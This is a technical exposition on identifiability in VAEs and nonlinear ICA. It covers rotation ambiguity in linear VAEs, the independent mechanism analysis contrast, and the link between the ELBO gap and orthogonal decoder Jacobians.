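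Real samples almost never have exactly equal eigenvalues, but when two are close, rotating the corresponding latents barely lowers the ELBO. By the gap formula, a 45-degree rotation of two latents lowers it by 0.22 nats (natural-log units) per observation when the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, but by only about 0.001 when they are 1.1 and 1. With eigenvalues this close, sampling error largely determines which directions the VAE recovers.

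A tie between a retained eigenvalue and the discarded ones can remove a latent altogether. Tipping and Bishop consider fitting two latents to data whose covariance matrix has eigenvalues 2, 1 and 1. The noise already accounts for a variance of 1 in every direction, so the second column of W is zero.

### Unique latents that are not the sources

If the eigenvalues of the data covariance are distinct, two linear VAEs trained to the optimum on the same data learn the same directions, up to order and sign. This uniqueness does not guarantee that either model has recovered the sources, because both could learn the same wrong directions.

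Let the true mixing be x = As, with independent sources of variance 1. The singular value decomposition A = USVᵀ splits the mixing into a rotation Vᵀ of the sources, a stretch S along the axes, and a second rotation U. The optimal decoder is US. As the noise vanishes, the encoder inverts this decoder and returns

z = Vᵀs.

If the sources are Gaussian, the data do not determine V, and the linear VAE in effect sets it to the identity. That choice is correct, up to order and sign, only if V is a signed permutation. Rolínek and colleagues show that, for distinct singular values, V is a signed permutation if and only if A has orthogonal columns.

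Consider the shear-like matrix

A = [[1, 0.5], [0, 1]],

so that x₁ = s₁ + 0.5 s₂ and x₂ = s₂. Its columns, (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), are not orthogonal. The matrix AᵀA is [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1.25]], with eigenvalues of about 1.64 and 0.61. They are distinct, so the optimum is unique up to order and sign. From the eigenvectors, the latents are

z₁ = 0.62 s₁ + 0.79 s₂

z₂ = −0.79 s₁ + 0.62 s₂,

which are the sources rotated by about 52 degrees. The decoder's columns are (1.01, 0.79) and (−0.48, 0.62). They are orthogonal, and they give the data the same covariance as A does.

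Using the true mixing A as the decoder would give the same likelihood but an ELBO lower by 0.11 nats per observation. Maximising the ELBO therefore leads to the wrong mixing, and neither more data nor a better optimiser would help.

The MCC for this solution is still about 0.79, because the best matching pairs s₁ with z₂ and s₂ with z₁, each with an absolute correlation of 0.79. Squaring the coefficients shows that each latent gets 62% of its variance from one source and 38% from the other. The score is not far above the 0.71 of a 45-degree rotation, so a seemingly respectable MCC can come from thoroughly mixed latents. Incomplete training doesn't explain the mixing, since this model is at its exact optimum.

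Allen, by contrast, calls V immaterial because any rotation of Gaussian latents leaves p(x) unchanged, and says that failing to recover it is "not a lack of identification". On this view, the true factors are the independent components along the principal directions, and the linear VAE does find them. This argument holds for Gaussian sources if the goal is to describe the data distribution, since s and Vᵀs then explain the data equally well. It doesn't help someone who wants to recover the original signals, such as the voices at a party. Reizinger and colleagues make the same distinction in discussing earlier work on VAEs, noting that ruling out rotations "does not imply recovering the true latents".

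Allen's argument also depends on the sources being Gaussian. If the two sources in the example were uniform, linear ICA would recover s₁ and s₂ from the same observations, but the linear VAE would still return z₁ and z₂, because its ELBO depends on the data only through their mean and covariance. A deeper encoder would not change this as long as the decoder stays linear and the prior Gaussian.

### Recovering Gaussian sources

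Orthogonal columns of unequal length reverse the outcome. Take

B = [[1.6, −0.6], [1.2, 0.8]],

whose columns have lengths 2 and 1 and a dot product of zero. BᵀB is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so V is the identity and the linear VAE returns the sources themselves, up to order and sign. The MCC is 1 even if both sources are Gaussian, a case in which linear ICA fails.

This does not contradict Comon's theorem, which allows every invertible mixing matrix. If the sources have unit variance and the mixing matrix is known to have orthogonal columns of distinct lengths, the covariance alone determines the matrix up to the order and signs of its columns. However, Gaussian data give no evidence that the true mixing matrix has this form. Let W be the decoder learned in the example with A. Gaussian sources mixed by A or by W produce the same distribution of x, so a linear VAE returns the same latents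 in both cases. Those latents score 0.79 if A was the true mixing matrix and 1 if W was.

Linear ICA relies on the shape of the source distributions. The linear VAE works for any shape, but it needs a mixing matrix with orthogonal columns and sources that contribute different amounts of variance to the data.

Rolínek and colleagues mapped points linearly from a unit square into three dimensions and trained a β-VAE, a VAE with an adjustable weight β on the KL term, on the result. With a diagonal posterior, the model scored 0.99 on a disentanglement measure that runs from 0 to 1, and its decoder's columns were orthogonal to within the reported precision. With a full posterior covariance, the average score fell to 0.71 and varied widely between runs. This comparison supports the view that the diagonal posterior causes the alignment. The experiment does not test recovery from a general linear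 mixture, because a decoder with orthogonal columns can match the square's axes this closely only if the mapping itself has nearly orthogonal columns.

Orthogonality also depends on the units of the observed variables. Doubling the second sensor's gain in the example with B changes the columns to (1.6, 2.4) and (−0.6, 1.6), which are no longer orthogonal. The linear VAE then returns the sources rotated by about 23 degrees, and the MCC drops from 1 to 0.92. Linear ICA is unaffected because the mixing matrix is still invertible.

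## Independent mechanism analysis: what it requires of the mixing

The linear VAE recovers its sources when the mixing matrix has orthogonal columns of different lengths. Gresele and colleagues proposed orthogonal columns as a condition on nonlinear mixing too, for reasons unrelated to VAEs. They derived the condition from causal inference and wanted it to exclude the known false solutions to nonlinear ICA.

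Researchers in causal inference often assume the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the process behind a set of variables consists of separate modules that do not influence or carry information about one another. At a cocktail party, what people say has nothing to do with where the microphones stand. Gresele and colleagues apply the principle within the mixing function. Column k of its Jacobian describes how speaker k affects the recordings, which depends on the speaker's position in the room. If nobody chose the speakers' positions to suit one another, the microphones or the acoustics, the columns should not be tuned to one another either. A concert hall violates this assumption because its designers want voices from different parts of the stage to reach the audience in much the same way, which makes the columns more alike.

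Independent mechanism analysis requires the columns of the mixing function's Jacobian to be orthogonal at each point. This condition is geometric rather than statistical because the mixing function is fixed. Its Jacobian has only one set of columns at each point, so the columns have no joint distribution to test for independence, as the sources do. Gresele and colleagues chose orthogonality as a substitute because independently chosen directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular.

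### Why independence of cause and mechanism is not enough

Earlier criteria compare a cause with the mechanism that turns it into an effect. The one closest to nonlinear ICA is information-geometric causal inference (IGCI). For a cause s on the unit cube with density p(s), it requires

∫ log |det J(s)| p(s) ds = ∫ log |det J(s)| ds,

where J is the Jacobian of the mechanism. The left side averages the log of the local stretching over the values that the cause actually takes, and the right side averages it evenly over the cube. The two differ if, for example, the cause tends to fall where the function stretches space most. IGCI treats such a coincidence as a sign that the assumed causal direction is wrong.

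The IGCI criterion is useful when researchers observe both cause and effect. In blind source separation, the sources are unobserved and their distribution is a modelling choice. The Darmois construction makes its outputs uniform, so p(s) = 1 and the two integrals are equal for any mixing function. An elementwise function can also make the sources of any other solution uniform, so IGCI doesn't rule out any solution, including the Darmois one.

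The trace method, the linear version, has the same weakness. It checks whether a mixing matrix is tuned to the covariance of its inputs, but it cannot detect any tuning when that covariance is the identity, and rescaling the sources in a linear ICA model can always make it the identity.

### The IMA contrast

IMA compares the effects of the sources with one another and ignores their distribution. Gresele and colleagues measure the departure from orthogonality at a point s by the local IMA contrast,

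c(f, s) = Σₖ log ‖∂f/∂sₖ‖ − log |det J(s)|.

The global contrast C(f, p) is the average of the local contrast c(f, s) over the source distribution p. The IMA principle requires the local contrast to be zero everywhere.

The contrast is never negative, because it compares two volumes. The absolute determinant is the volume of the parallelepiped whose edges are the Jacobian's columns, and the product of the column lengths is the volume of a rectangular box with edges of the same lengths. If we build the parallelepiped one edge at a time, each new edge multiplies the volume by its height above the space that the earlier edges span. This height is at most the edge's length, with equality only if the edge is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The parallelepiped is therefore never larger than the box, and the volumes are equal exactly when the columns are orthogonal. This is a form of Hadamard's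 inequality, which also gave the gap for the linear VAE. With two sources and an angle θ between the columns, the contrast is −log |sin θ|.

For polar coordinates, the columns have lengths 1 and r and the determinant is r, so

c = log 1 + log r − log r = 0

at every point. The matrix A = [[1, 0.5], [0, 1]] has columns of lengths 1 and √1.25 and a determinant of 1, so its contrast is ½ log 1.25, or about 0.112. This is also the ELBO penalty, in nats per observation, that A incurred as the decoder of a linear VAE, because the gap formula reduces to the contrast as the noise vanishes. The contrast does not measure nonlinearity: the polar map is strongly nonlinear and satisfies IMA, while A is linear and does not.

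Reordering the sources only reorders the columns of the Jacobian, and applying a separate invertible function to each source only rescales them. Neither changes the angles between columns, so the global contrast is the same for all models that agree up to permutation and elementwise reparameterisation. These are the ambiguities that nonlinear ICA cannot resolve. A similar condition on the rows would lack this property, because rescaling one source changes the angles between rows. Rotating the observations also leaves the contrast unchanged.

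### Excluding the Darmois solutions

Gresele and colleagues proved that if at least two observed variables depend on each other, every Darmois solution has a strictly positive global contrast. The proof uses the fact that the construction's Jacobian is triangular. Its determinant is therefore the product of its diagonal entries, and each column is at least as long as its diagonal entry, so the contrast can be zero only if all off-diagonal entries are zero. The Darmois mixing function would then act on each latent separately, and the observed variables would be independent, which contradicts the premise.

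If the true mixing satisfies IMA, the contrast therefore distinguishes it from every Darmois solution. Gresele and colleagues showed this for polar coordinates with a uniform radius and a uniform angle, where the contrast is zero for the true mixing and positive for the Darmois solution.

The assumption that the observations are dependent is necessary. Suppose the angle is uniform over a full turn and the radius has density r exp(−r²/2). Then x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussians. The Darmois construction transforms each of them separately, so its contrast is zero, and we cannot use orthogonality to tell whether the sources were the radius and angle or x₁ and x₂.

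The theorem also gives no guarantee if the true mixing violates IMA. For example, the shear x₁ = s₁ + s₂, x₂ = s₂ has a contrast of ½ log 2, or 0.35. With uniform sources, the Darmois solution that processes x₁ first has the mixing function x₁ = √(2z₁), x₂ = z₂√(2z₁) for x₁ below 1. Its local contrast there is ½ log(1 + z₂²), which averages 0.13, and the average is the same for x₁ above 1. The false solution is therefore closer to orthogonal than the true mixing, and minimising the contrast would favour it.

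### Excluding the rotated-Gaussian solutions

The second theorem concerns the false solutions that convert the sources to Gaussians, rotate them and convert them back. It assumes that the true mixing is conformal, so its Jacobian columns are orthogonal and equally long at each point. It also assumes that the rotation combines at least one non-Gaussian source with others, rather than simply moving its axis onto another axis. Under these conditions, the false solutions have a positive contrast.

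The case of two sources shows why. Let aₖ be the slope of the function that converts a standard Gaussian value zₖ into source k, and let ℓ be the common length of the columns. After a rotation by θ, the columns, expressed in the Gaussian coordinates, have the dot product

ℓ² (a₁² − a₂²) sin θ cos θ,

up to sign. The slope a₁ depends only on z₁, and a₂ only on z₂. They can be equal everywhere only if both are constant, which means that both sources are Gaussian with the same variance. Otherwise the dot product is nonzero somewhere, unless θ is a multiple of 90 degrees. Linear ICA fails for several Gaussian sources, and a conformal mixture of equal-variance Gaussian sources has the same problem here.

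Even with non-Gaussian sources, a mixing function whose Jacobian has orthogonal columns does not guarantee that the sources can be recovered. Suppose two independent sources are uniform on (0, 1), and the mixing function applies the inverse Gaussian distribution function Φ⁻¹ to each, so that the observations are independent standard Gaussians. Rotating the observations leaves their distribution unchanged, so a second model can apply Φ⁻¹ to its own uniform latents, rotate the result and generate the same data. Its Jacobian also has orthogonal columns, but each of its latents depends on both sources. The second theorem does not apply because the slope of Φ⁻¹ varies, so the columns of the first model's Jacobian usually differ in length.

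IMA therefore does not guarantee identifiability in every case, although it excludes the best-known counterexamples under the stated conditions. Gresele and colleagues did not claim full identifiability. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) still found no comprehensive account of when IMA identifies the sources, and *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes full identifiability from IMA alone as unknown. Proofs exist for narrower classes of mixing functions, including conformal maps.

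*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) makes the stronger claim that orthogonal columns and independent sources together give identifiability unless several sources are Gaussian. The example with Φ⁻¹ contradicts this claim unless further conditions are added. Excluding Gaussian sources is not enough, because an elementwise function can turn them into uniform ones without affecting orthogonality.

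### First experiments

Gresele and colleagues tested the contrast on synthetic data with uniform sources. Their main mixing functions were random Möbius transformations of the form

f(s) = R(s − b)/‖s − b‖²,

where R is an orthogonal matrix and b is a point outside the cube of possible source values. These functions are conformal and nonlinear. To learn Darmois solutions from finite data, they trained normalising flows, which are invertible neural networks with a computable likelihood, and forced the Jacobian to be triangular.

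For 1,000 random mixtures of two sources, every learnt Darmois solution had a contrast clearly above zero. In a test with 50 mixtures for each of 2, 3, 5 and 10 sources, the contrasts generally increased with the number of sources. Another 50 runs used randomly scaled and shifted polar coordinates, which satisfy IMA without being conformal. The smallest Darmois contrast in those runs was 0.01, so the margin above zero can be narrow.

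They then used the contrast as a penalty. They trained flows with unrestricted Jacobians to maximise

E[log p(x)] − w · C(f̂, p),

where f̂ is the learnt mixing function and p the distribution of the latents. The weight w was 0, 0.5 or 1, and w = 0 is ordinary maximum likelihood. For any positive w, the objective is a lower bound on the average log-likelihood, and it equals the log-likelihood only when the contrast is zero.

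In experiments with 5 and 7 sources and 50 models for each penalty weight, most flows fitted the data well at every weight. Only the penalised flows tended to recover the sources, as measured by a higher MCC based on Spearman correlation. They also did better on a second score, which compares the Jacobians of the true mixing and the learnt unmixing. Weights of 0.5 and 1 gave similar results. When the true mixing was linear and orthogonal, the penalised flows recovered the sources almost perfectly, while the unpenalised ones typically did not. The unpenalised flows fitted the data just as well, so their failure to recover the sources illustrates the non-identifiability of nonlinear ICA.

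FastICA, a standard linear method, also outperformed the unpenalised flows on these data. Its median score was lower than the penalised flows', as one would expect when the true mixing is nonlinear. However, the penalty requires a lot of computation, which grows with the cube of the number of dimensions.

### When the mixing only roughly satisfies IMA

These experiments mostly used mixing functions that satisfy IMA exactly, which real ones are unlikely to do. Sliwa, Ghosh and colleagues therefore mixed five sources with random neural networks of 2 to 20 layers, using 20 networks for each depth (*Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning*, 2022). Every layer had an orthogonal weight matrix, but the nonlinearities between layers made the network as a whole less orthogonal, and the contrast of the true mixing grew with depth. Up to about 10 to 12 layers,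 the learnt Darmois solutions still had higher contrasts than the true mixing.

The penalty also continued to help. With few layers, most penalised flows had an MCC near 1, while the scores of unpenalised flows varied widely. Beyond about ten layers the two sets of scores overlapped, but the penalised flows still had the higher average. In a test with ten four-layer networks, the standard penalties on the absolute or squared size of the weights did not improve recovery, so the benefit comes from the orthogonality and not from regularisation in general.

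These results depend heavily on the orthogonal weight matrices. When Sliwa and colleagues instead drew the weights from a uniform distribution, as earlier studies of nonlinear ICA had done, the Darmois solutions had lower contrasts than the true mixing for networks of two to five layers. Choosing the more orthogonal solution would therefore have selected the wrong one. The shear is a small example of the same reversal.

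Sliwa and colleagues also found that ordinary maximum likelihood moved away from orthogonality during training, with the contrast rising alongside the likelihood. For two latents z and Jacobian columns a and b at an angle θ, the log-likelihood of an observation is

log p(x) = log p(z) − log ‖a‖ − log ‖b‖ − log |sin θ|.

The last term grows as the columns become parallel, and its gradient is steep when θ is small. Sliwa and colleagues suggest that this term dominates training. That may explain how the model changes during training, but not which solution it reaches, because all models that fit the data exactly have the same likelihood. Setting w = 1 removes the last term. Among models with the same p(z) and determinant, the objective is then highest for the one with orthogonal columns.

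### How plausible are orthogonal columns?

Gresele and colleagues justify orthogonality by supposing that the direction of each source's influence is drawn independently and uniformly at random. The dot product of two such unit vectors in m dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√m. In 10,000 dimensions, the angle between them is typically within about half a degree of 90°.

Small deviations add up when there are many sources, however. The table gives the average contrast of ten directions drawn in this way.

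| Observed dimensions | Average contrast of ten random directions |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 0.0023 |

The argument supports IMA only when the observed variables greatly outnumber the sources. The original theorems and experiments assume equal numbers of each, and random directions are then far from orthogonal. Even five random directions in five dimensions have an average contrast of 2.4. This probably explains much of the reversal that Sliwa and colleagues observed with uniform weights.

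Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2023) extended IMA to data with more observed variables than sources in *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis*. They assume that the observations lie in an m-dimensional space, on a surface with as many dimensions as there are sources. Images might have this structure, with a few properties of a scene determining thousands of pixels. The Jacobian J is then not square and has no determinant, so the contrast uses ½ log det(JᵀJ) instead of log |det J|. Both are the log of the volume that J's columns span.

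For d sources and a linear mixing with independent random columns, Ghosh and colleagues proved that the contrast is at most δ with probability at least

1 − exp(2 log d − κ(m − 1)δ²/d²)

when m is much larger than d. Here κ is a constant whose value they do not specify. For a fixed tolerance δ, the bound requires m to grow roughly as d² log d.

They obtained the same bound for a class of nonlinear functions. In this class, each source traces its own path through the observed space, made of short straight segments in random directions with smoothed corners, and the observation is the sum of the points on these paths. Column k of the Jacobian then depends only on source k, so no source can alter the effect of another. The class excludes even polar coordinates, where the effect of a change in angle depends on the radius. Such interactions are common in images, where moving a large object changes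 more pixels than moving a small one. The result makes orthogonality plausible for additive mixing, but it doesn't show that typical nonlinear mixing functions have nearly orthogonal Jacobian columns.

Ghosh and colleagues also extended the exclusion theorems, but only for conformal maps. The Darmois construction does not apply directly when the number of observed variables differs from the number of sources, so they applied it to a rotated copy of the sources. They proved that the resulting solution has a positive contrast if at most one source is Gaussian.

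A more basic objection is that IMA, like recovery by the linear VAE, depends on the units of measurement. Suppose we record x₂ in the polar example in units half as large, which doubles its values. The columns become (cos φ, 2 sin φ) and (−r sin φ, 2r cos φ), and their dot product is 3r sin φ cos φ, so they are orthogonal only where φ is a multiple of 90 degrees. The average contrast over a full turn rises from 0 to log(9/8), or about 0.12. The sources and the physical process are the same, but the mixing no longer satisfies IMA.

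Rescaling all the observed variables by the same factor preserves orthogonality. The condition is therefore easier to defend when the variables are all of the same kind, as with pixels or identical microphones. A dataset that combines temperatures with voltages has no natural scale, and the routine step of rescaling each variable to unit variance can create or destroy orthogonality. For linear mixtures, whitening the data, which makes the observed variables uncorrelated with unit variance, always makes the columns of the mixing matrix orthogonal. But every rotation of the whitened data then has zero contrast too, so orthogonality no longer helps to choose between the rotations.

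With many observed variables, the effect of units depends on how unequal the scales are. Random columns stay nearly orthogonal under moderate stretching. If the axes are stretched by factors D₁, …, D_m, the typical dot product between normalised columns is about the same as in

(Σ Dᵢ²)² / Σ Dᵢ⁴

unstretched dimensions. Doubling half of 10,000 axes leaves the equivalent of about 7,350 dimensions, which is still plenty. Stretching a single axis by a factor of 100 leaves the equivalent of only about four.

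## How the VAE training objective favours orthogonal decoders

For a linear VAE, the gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO approaches the IMA contrast as the decoder's noise goes to zero. Reizinger and colleagues proved in 2022 that this also holds for nonlinear decoders, so when the noise is small, the best ELBO a decoder can reach is close to its log-likelihood minus its IMA contrast. Ordinary VAE training then maximises nearly the same objective that Gresele and colleagues used to train their penalised flows, with the penalty weight w fixed at 1.

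### The assumptions

The theorem assumes the following:

- There are as many latents as observed variables.
- The latents are independent and share one smooth density, which is positive on the whole real line. The second derivative of its logarithm is never positive (the density is *log-concave*), and the second and third derivatives are bounded.
- The decoder adds Gaussian noise with the same variance, 1/γ², in every direction.
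- The encoder outputs a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance, and its mean and variance networks can represent any function of x.
- The decoder function f̂ maps the whole latent space one-to-one onto the whole observation space. Both f̂ and its inverse have continuous second derivatives, and their first and second derivatives are bounded.
- The noise is small but not zero, and the results describe what happens as γ grows.

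The theorem allows a standard Gaussian prior but not a uniform one. The last condition on the decoder excludes polar coordinates, because the inverse map becomes infinitely steep as the radius approaches zero. The theorem doesn't require the decoder to satisfy IMA or fit the data, so it can be used to compare good decoders with bad ones.

### The encoder inverts the decoder

Earlier analyses of low-noise VAEs took for granted that a well-trained encoder inverts the decoder. Reizinger and colleagues call this property self-consistency and prove it. For any fixed decoder and any observation x, at least one best encoder output exists, and every such output satisfies

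μ(x) = f̂⁻¹(x) + O(1/γ), σₖ(x)² = O(1/γ²).

The notation O(1/γ) stands for an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/γ.

The proof traps the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior between two bounds. The upper bound comes from a simple trial encoder, with mean f̂⁻¹(x) and every standard deviation equal to 1/γ. Its divergence stays finite as γ grows, and the best encoder must do at least as well. The lower bound contains the term

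(γ²/2B²) · ( ‖f̂⁻¹(x) − μ(x)‖² + Σₖ σₖ(x)² ),

where B limits how steep the inverse decoder can be. This term would exceed the upper bound for large γ unless the bracket shrank like 1/γ², which gives both rates. A further argument improves the rate for the mean to 1/γ².

Because the encoder can represent any function, it can give the best output for each x separately. Training both networks together then amounts to choosing the decoder whose average ELBO is highest when it is paired with its best encoder.

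### Why the gap does not vanish with the noise

Let z₀ = f̂⁻¹(x), and let J be the decoder's Jacobian at z₀, with columns J₁, …, J_d. When the noise is small, only latents close to z₀ could have produced x. The decoder is nearly linear over such a short distance, and the prior is nearly constant. The true posterior is therefore approximately proportional to

exp( −(γ²/2) ‖J(z − z₀)‖² ),

which is a Gaussian with covariance (1/γ²)(JᵀJ)⁻¹. The off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ are the dot products of J's columns, so the covariance is diagonal exactly when the columns are orthogonal.

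If they are not orthogonal, the encoder has to settle for the closest diagonal Gaussian. Its variances are

σₖ² = 1 / ( γ²‖Jₖ‖² − (log p)″(z₀ₖ) ) + O(1/γ³),

where (log p)″ is the second derivative of the log-density of a single latent. For a standard Gaussian prior it is −1, so the denominator becomes 1 + γ²‖Jₖ‖². A latent with a strong effect on x therefore gets a small variance.

Suppose the two columns of J have length 1 and meet at 60 degrees. The true posterior then has variances of about 1.33/γ² and a correlation of −0.5, while the best diagonal Gaussian has variances of 1/γ² and no correlation. The divergence between them is −log sin 60°, or 0.144 nats. Raising γ from 10 to 1,000 reduces the encoder's standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.001, but the divergence stays the same. Both distributions shrink at the same rate and keep their shapes.

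In general, the divergence between the two Gaussians is

½ ( Σₖ log(γ²‖Jₖ‖²) − log det(γ²JᵀJ) ) = Σₖ log ‖Jₖ‖ − log |det J|.

The factors of γ cancel, and what remains is the local IMA contrast. This gives the theorem of Reizinger and colleagues:

best ELBO(x) = log p(x) − c(f̂, z₀) + O(1/γ²).

The preference for orthogonal columns depends on the noise having equal variance in every direction. If the noise had a covariance matrix N, the posterior covariance would be (JᵀN⁻¹J)⁻¹, and the ELBO would favour decoders for which the columns of N^(−1/2)J are orthogonal, rather than those of J. Doubling x₂ in the polar example destroyed orthogonality, but doubling the decoder's noise standard deviation on x₂ would compensate. Assuming equal noise therefore fixes the units in which a VAE favours orthogonal columns.

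### An objective without the determinant

In the low-noise limit, the log-likelihood is log p(z₀) − log |det J|, the formula that normalising flows use. Subtracting the contrast cancels the determinant:

best ELBO(x) → log p(z₀) − Σₖ log ‖Jₖ‖.

The formal proof reaches this expression directly from the two terms of the ELBO. Encoder noise with standard deviation σₖ moves the reconstruction along column k and adds about ‖Jₖ‖²σₖ² to the expected squared error. The KL term rewards larger values of σₖ. Together, the terms that depend on σₖ are

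log σₖ − (γ²/2) ‖Jₖ‖² σₖ².

The maximum is at σₖ = 1/(γ‖Jₖ‖), where the value is −log ‖Jₖ‖ plus terms that are the same for every decoder. As in the linear case, only the columns' lengths affect the expected error, and for a given determinant the product of those lengths is smallest when the columns are orthogonal.

Allen argues that errors in this proof make it invalid. One step bounds the difference between two squared lengths, |‖a‖² − ‖b‖²|, by ‖a − b‖². This bound fails for the numbers 6 and 5, whose squares differ by 11 while the square of their difference is 1. A correct bound is ‖a − b‖ · (‖a‖ + ‖b‖). In the proof, ‖a − b‖ is of order 1/γ², and the two lengths are of order 1/γ. The error in the squared reconstruction is then of order 1/γ³, which becomes 1/γ in the ELBO after multiplication by γ². The limit still holds, but this argument guarantees convergence only at the rate 1/γ instead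 of 1/γ².

Allen's second objection is to a missing cross term, and including this term changes the bound only by a constant factor. The theorem assumes that the decoder's second derivatives are bounded, contrary to Allen's third objection, which is that the proof drops a term involving them without this assumption.

The theorem is also limited to one fixed decoder at a time. The error depends on how steep and how curved the decoder is, so it may not shrink if training produces steeper decoders as γ grows. Convergence of the objective therefore does not by itself prove that the best decoder converges.

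Setting this aside, the average of the limiting objective over the data is

−(entropy of the data) − KL( data ‖ model ) − (average IMA contrast).

The first term does not depend on the decoder. If the true mixing satisfies IMA and the prior matches the sources, the true mixing makes the other two terms zero, and no decoder can do better. Any other decoder that fits the data perfectly and whose Jacobian has orthogonal columns does equally well, so the objective selects the true sources only if no such alternative exists.

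If the true mixing violates IMA, the objective may score a decoder that fits the data less well above the true mixing. For example, a decoder scores higher if it differs from the data distribution by 0.05 nats but its contrast is 0.10 nats lower than that of the true mixing. More data would not change this, because the fit and contrast terms are both averages per observation. The problem does not arise for a linear VAE on Gaussian data, where some decoder with orthogonal columns always fits perfectly.

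### Where the idea came from

Rolínek and colleagues first argued that diagonal posteriors favour orthogonal columns in nonlinear decoders, using a linear approximation of the decoder around each data point. Their argument applies to a *polarised regime*, in which the encoder leaves some latents unused and encodes the rest with little noise.

*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) built a practical method on this argument. If training favours one set of axes, good models trained from different random starts should agree up to order and sign, while bad ones should disagree in different ways. The paper therefore ranked models, without labels, by how well their latents matched those of other runs, and tested the ranking on 5,400 models. Agreement between runs is evidence that the objective favours a particular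 solution, but not that this solution is the true one, since linear VAEs can agree perfectly on the wrong axes.

Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, asked more generally how the posterior family affects the decoder a VAE learns. They approximated the VAE objective as the objective of an ordinary autoencoder without noise, plus explicit penalties on the decoder's first or second derivatives. Like Rolínek and colleagues, they relied on an approximation around a point. Reizinger and colleagues added a proof that the encoder inverts the decoder, a limit with an error bound, and the connection to IMA.

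Their result contradicts an earlier account of the same limit. *SurVAE Flows* (2020), by Nielsen and colleagues, describes normalising flows and VAEs in one framework, where flows use invertible transformations and VAEs use random ones. According to Reizinger and colleagues, Nielsen and colleagues also argued that a VAE with a deterministic decoder maximises the exact log-likelihood, as a flow does. If so, a VAE would be no better than a flow at finding the true sources.

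The two accounts differ in how they treat the zero-noise limit. Nielsen and colleagues assumed that the encoder inverts the decoder and that setting the noise to zero causes no difficulty. But at zero noise the posterior is a single point, and the KL divergence is undefined. At any positive noise level, a diagonal Gaussian may fail to match the posterior's shape, and the gap approaches the contrast as the noise shrinks.

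Reizinger and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Dai and Wipf that a VAE whose encoder has a full covariance matrix can fit essentially any data while its gap tends to zero. The proof uses the Darmois construction as the decoder, so the resulting latents can be thorough mixtures of the sources. Without restricting the covariance to be diagonal, the objective does not penalise such solutions.

### Synthetic experiments

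Reizinger and colleagues first tested self-consistency. They mixed three Gaussian sources with a three-layer network that does not satisfy IMA, drew 60,000 samples, and trained VAEs with γ² set to 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000, using 20 random seeds for each value. The encoder's variances fell in proportion to 1/γ² and agreed with the formula based on the lengths of the Jacobian's columns.

The encoder's means also approached the inverse of the decoder, although not at exactly the predicted rate. Reizinger and colleagues measured this indirectly, by decoding the mean and comparing the result with x, because a trained decoder may not be invertible. They suggest that the deviation from the predicted rate comes from the encoder's limited size or from the difficulty of training with a large γ², which makes the reconstruction term very large.

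A second experiment compared the ELBO with its two candidate limits, the exact log-likelihood and the penalised log-likelihood. The mixing was a two-layer network with triangular weight matrices and a contrast of 7.07, which put the two limits far apart. With two sources, the columns would have to meet at only 0.05 degrees to produce that contrast. Reizinger and colleagues fixed the decoder to the true mixing and trained only the encoder, again for values of γ² between 10 and 100,000. As γ² grew, the ELBO approached the penalised log-likelihood and stayed about 7 nats below the exact one. When they repeated the test with a mixing whose contrast was zero, all three quantities coincided, as expected.

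This is strong evidence for the limit, since the two candidates differed so much. It is weaker evidence about which solution training reaches, because the decoder was already correct and the encoder's mean was fixed to the true inverse for the first 30 epochs (passes through the data) to keep training stable.

The third experiment tested how well the VAE recovered three uniform sources mixed by Möbius transformations, which are conformal and therefore satisfy IMA. As γ² increased, the learnt decoders' contrasts fell and the MCC rose. Reizinger and colleagues then set γ² to 100,000 and applied a volume-preserving linear map after the Möbius transformation, using 100 random seeds. The resulting true mixings had contrasts between 0.40 and 6.76, and the MCC fell as the contrast rose.

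These results agree with the theory but lie outside the theorem's assumptions. The prior was uniform, like the sources, because a Möbius transformation is undefined at one point and the latents have to avoid that point. No nonlinear conformal map could have met the assumptions, because in two or more dimensions the only conformal maps that take the whole space one-to-one onto itself are combinations of shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling.

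The MCC may have fallen because the VAE found an orthogonal decoder that fits the data but has the wrong latents, or because it fit the data less closely to reduce the contrast, and the MCC does not distinguish between these explanations.

### An exact identity for the posterior covariance

The theorem describes a limit, but real VAEs have a finite amount of noise. Allen starts from an identity that holds at any noise level. For a standard Gaussian prior and a Gaussian encoder with the best possible covariance matrix Σ,

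Σ⁻¹ = I + γ² · E[ JᵀJ − Σᵢ (xᵢ − f̂ᵢ(z)) Hᵢ ].

The average is over z drawn from the encoder's distribution, J is the Jacobian at z, and Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the decoder's i-th output.

The identity follows from setting the gradient of the ELBO with respect to Σ to zero. The entropy of the encoder's distribution contributes ½Σ⁻¹ to this gradient, and the average of log p(x, z) over that distribution contributes the rest. Because the distribution is Gaussian, the gradient of this average is half the average matrix of second derivatives of log p(x, z) with respect to z (Price's or Bonnet's theorem). The prior gives the identity matrix I, and the decoder gives the other two terms.

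The last term, the curvature term, multiplies each reconstruction error by the curvature of the corresponding output. It is zero for a linear decoder, and the identity then reduces to the posterior covariance of probabilistic PCA. For a nonlinear decoder, it is small compared with JᵀJ when the noise is low, because the errors are small and largely average out, but it can matter when there is more noise.

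Allen concludes that diagonal posteriors encourage the right-hand side to be diagonal, and with it the decoder's derivatives. The identity alone does not establish this, because optimising an encoder that can adjust only the diagonal entries of Σ sets only the diagonal part of the gradient to zero. In the example with columns at 60 degrees, the best diagonal encoder leaves off-diagonal entries of γ²/2 on the right and zeros on the left. The full identity holds for a diagonal encoder only if the optimal full covariance matrix is itself diagonal. The pressure towards orthogonality comes from training the decoder, which can raise the ELBO by making the true posterior easier to match.

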